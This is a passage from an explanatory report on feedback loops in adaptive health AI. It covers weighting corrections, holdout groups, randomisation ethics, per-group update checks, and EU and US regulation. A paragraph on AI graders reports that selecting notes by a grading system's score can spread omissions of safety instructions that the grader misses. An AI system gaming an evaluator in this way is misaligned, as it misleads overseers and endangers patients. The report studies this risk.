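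(1/n) · Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

where the sum covers everyone who got the prompt, yᵢ is a person's gain, pᵢ was their chance of getting it, and n is the total number of users. This gives (100 × 40/0.1 + 900 × 20/0.9)/2,000, which is the correct 30 minutes.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because the 100 older users now account for half of it. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 60 minutes within each group, the standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.2 minutes, and the 1,000 weighted records are only as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. If 1 percent of older users had received the prompt, the remaining 910 records would be only as informative as about 40. If no older users had received it, weighting could not correct the estimate because there would be no records from them to weight.

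Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that this kind of weighting can have extreme variance and recommends reporting the effective sample size, which is 360 in this example. Developers can also cap the weights, but that brings back some of the selection bias. Capping the weights at 5 and dividing by their sum would give an estimate of about 27 minutes.

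The weights are only as accurate as the recorded probabilities. Zhao argues that researchers should report these probabilities as part of the policy instead of leaving them in the code. PEARL's rate of exploration, for example, is unclear. Weighting also cannot correct for the missing data from people who deleted the app, since they have no later records to weight.

Exploration only slightly reduces the benefit of a low-risk app. If strength prompts add 40 minutes a week and walking prompts add 30, choosing between them at random a tenth of the time and otherwise sending strength prompts lowers the average gain by half a minute a week. However, the loss can be larger for people whom one of the prompts harms. The counterexample by Raghavan and colleagues also shows that exploration doesn't guarantee that a minority will do better.

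### Leaving some people without advice

Developers can break an outcome loop by training the next model on data from a holdout group, whose members get no advice or whose clinicians see no score. Choosing at random between two messages does not show what would have happened without either.

Suppose a hospital withholds a score from 1,000 patients, of whom about 10 percent will deteriorate. The standard error of the estimated risk is just under 1 percentage point. If 50 of these patients belong to a minority, the standard error for them is about 4 points, so the hospital could not reliably tell a risk of 10 percent from one of 15. Withholding the score from more minority patients would make the estimate more precise, but it would deny a score that might help them to more people in the group that most needs better data.

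### The dispute over randomisation

Adam and colleagues argue against random decisions in hospitals because inconsistent advice could make clinicians lose trust in a model. But mobile health researchers routinely randomise decisions, as in PEARL and DIAMANTE. HeartSteps helped to establish the micro-randomised trial, in which software re-randomises each person at every decision.

These positions mostly concern different decisions. A random choice between two walking messages is easy to justify when both are harmless, nobody knows which works better, and the step count arrives within a day. Randomness is harder to justify in predicting death. A clinician who saw opposite alerts for two nearly identical patients would have good reason to distrust both, and a wrong alert could lead them to withdraw treatment. Zhao likewise writes that a mobile intervention may permit rapid randomisation that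 would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

The harm that the worst option could do is a better guide to what a system can safely randomise than whether the decision takes place in a hospital or on a phone. Hospitals can randomise some things, such as reminder calls. An app should not choose at random whether to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or set random calorie limits for someone with an eating disorder.

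Hospitals can also avoid much of the inconsistency that worries Adam and colleagues. They can withhold a score instead of changing it, or turn the model on and off by ward or by month, so that each clinician works under one rule at a time. Randomising whole wards usually requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to resemble one another. Once good evidence shows that a model saves lives, withholding it to obtain cleaner training data becomes ethically hard to defend.

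### Recording what the software influenced

Where randomisation is unacceptable, good records matter more. For each recommendation, a developer could store the model version, the advice, the probability that the system would choose it, when the person saw it and what they did next. Zhao recommends recording how software presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and when they override it.

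These records help developers find outcome and feature loops and correct for them, for example by reweighting records or dropping suspect cases, but they do not break a loop by themselves. Kamran and colleagues needed the times of clinicians' orders to judge whether the first Epic sepsis model's warnings came early enough. There is less evidence that including such records repairs a retrained model, since Vaid and colleagues got only mixed results when they tried it.

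Storage costs little, but clinicians have limited time. Version 2 of the Epic model flagged about 4,480 stays in the Boston test. A ten-second explanation of the response to each one would take about 12 hours in total. That seems manageable, although repeated alerts for the same patient would multiply the time needed, and busy clinicians might click whatever answer is quickest.

AI-written text in clinical notes needs its own label. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. If a clinician rewrote half of a note, labelling the whole note "AI-assisted" doesn't show which parts the AI wrote, so a hospital would do better to keep both the draft and the signed version. Developers could then control how much human and synthetic text they use in training.

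Developers should also record who or what judged a note correct. They increasingly use one AI system to grade another's notes and keep whichever version scores best. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a note that omits an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the grading system misses the omission, selecting for high scores can make such omissions more common, even without retraining. In research they cite, eight grader designs were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend recording the source of every training label and testing changes on cases not used in development.

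Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposes scoring every diagnosis code from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to reflect the patient's condition rather than billing needs. The idea is untested, and it could reinforce existing bias because the score depends partly on how common the diagnosis is among similar patients. If doctors have long missed heart disease in women, a correct diagnosis in a woman could get a low score, and the next model would give it less weight.

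### Checking each group before releasing an update

Monitoring can stop a loop even when nobody knows its cause. Before each release, a developer tests the current and new versions on the same unseen cases, separately for each group. The developer does not release the new version if it is worse for any group by more than a preset limit. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want developers to set criteria in advance for withdrawing a version already in use.

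Software can enforce such a rule. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes systems that block an update if it fails to meet a safety threshold or lacks a record of its origins. Few of the studies tested their methods in realistic use, so the review is stronger evidence that developers can build these controls than that the controls protect patients.

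The main difficulty is detecting a loss of accuracy in small groups. Suppose the current version gives correct predictions for 80 percent of a group, and the new version for only 70 percent. With 50 test cases, a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect the fall only about half the time. With 500, it would almost always detect it. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a developer checks 20 independent groups at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, even when nothing has changed.

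A rule that blocks an update only when harm is statistically significant would protect large groups better than small ones. Zhao notes that a noisy result showing no difference is not evidence of equal effect. One solution is to require evidence that the update is not much worse for a group, and to collect more data when the result is unclear. This may delay updates that would have helped everyone else.

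Monitoring can miss a self-fulfilling prediction, so test cases should come, where possible, from people who received randomised advice or no advice. If retraining stops, the old model may fit current patients less well, and it still influences the records.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

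It is unclear how much retraining Article 15(4) of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) covers. A high-risk system that refitted its model every week, as PEARL did, would clearly continue to learn. A hospital model that the developer retrains once a year and releases as a new version might not. The word "input" is also ambiguous. The Act defines input data, which a system uses to produce an output, separately from training data. On a narrow reading, Article 15(4) would apply less naturally to retraining than to a sepsis score that changes after a doctor orders a drug. The reference to systems that continue to learn supports a broader reading, one that includes training data.

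The provision also sets no numerical limit and requires no specific test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, and most of the health products it covers are medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside conformity assessment. The Act also lists certain uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare services. EU device law does not treat software intended only for lifestyle and wellbeing as a medical device, so most fitness, sleep and diet apps fall outside Article 15(4), even if they learn from their users.

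The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for medical devices to 2 August 2028, so no developer has to comply with them yet. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment does not settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

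The duty could still be narrowed for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that developers can skip some of the AI Act's requirements, possibly including Article 15. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's product list (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). Article 15 does not apply directly to products in that section. The July amendment moved machinery there but not medical devices.

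The amendment also allows developers of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health status, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, but it creates no duty to check them for bias.

The conditions could make slow feedback loops hard to study. Developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and they may not give other parties access to it. Developers might therefore be unable to compare the same groups over many years or let outside researchers do so.

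### US rules on updates, wellness and decision support

In the United States, a maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The agency issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The main parts of a plan are the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA approves a plan, the maker can release covered updates without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

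The safeguards described above would fit well in such a plan. A maker could commit to testing every update on patients whose clinicians saw no score, and to blocking any update that performs worse for a named group. But makers need a plan only if they want this easier route, and few of the AI devices authorised in 2024 had a plan.

Many consumer apps never reach this stage. By statute, software is not a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy revised in January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules for low-risk products with only wellness uses. Neither the statutory exclusion nor the enforcement policy depends on whether the software adapts or whose data it learned from.

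The policy allows some references to disease. An app can claim that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. DIAMANTE's walking messages could therefore qualify if a company sold them as support for living well with type 2 diabetes, but probably not as a treatment for depression.

Some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood oxygen can also qualify as general wellness products if they do not guide medical care. Values that resemble clinical readings need validation, and the FDA gives manufacturers' own tests and peer-reviewed research as examples. Schipper and colleagues found that published studies of wearables have included few people with dark skin. Such evidence may therefore provide little information about errors in this group. The law firm Covington concludes in *FDA Issues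 Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) that the revision may help innovation but introduces new ambiguities.

A separate exemption covers some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely on it alone. The FDA calls this software "Non-Device CDS" (clinical decision support). The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, but according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it kept many of its existing policies.

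The table applies these rules to four hypothetical products. A product's actual status would depend on its design and on its maker's claims.

| Product | US device rules | EU Article 15(4) |
|---|---|---|
| App that learns which walking reminders work, with no medical claims | Outside | Outside |
| The same app, sold as help for living well with type 2 diabetes | Not enforced if low-risk | Probably outside, unless its purpose makes it a medical device |
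| Software that tells patients how much insulin to take | Covered | Covered from August 2028 if it continues to learn |
| Software that suggests treatments to doctors and explains why | May be exempt | Probably covered from August 2028 if it continues to learn |

General chatbots are harder to classify because both legal systems rely heavily on the maker's stated purpose. If a company does not present its chatbot as a tool for diagnosis or treatment, the device rules may not apply, even though many people use it that way.

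### A voluntary standard for health data

STANDING Together is a set of international consensus recommendations, published in 2024, on the diversity and transparency of health datasets. Under the recommendations, dataset creators should document how they collected the data, who is included or missing, how they defined categories such as ethnicity, and any known biases. Developers who use the data should identify groups at risk of harm, compare their systems' performance across those groups, and report what they find. Following the recommendations is voluntary, including for wellness apps.

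They mainly expose representation and label bias before training. Stummer notes that they do not address whether diagnosis codes accurately describe patients' conditions. An adaptive app also creates a new dataset every time it retrains, so documentation written at launch soon goes out of date. A developer could update the documentation with each version and add how many users in each group had left and how many of the new records followed the app's own advice.
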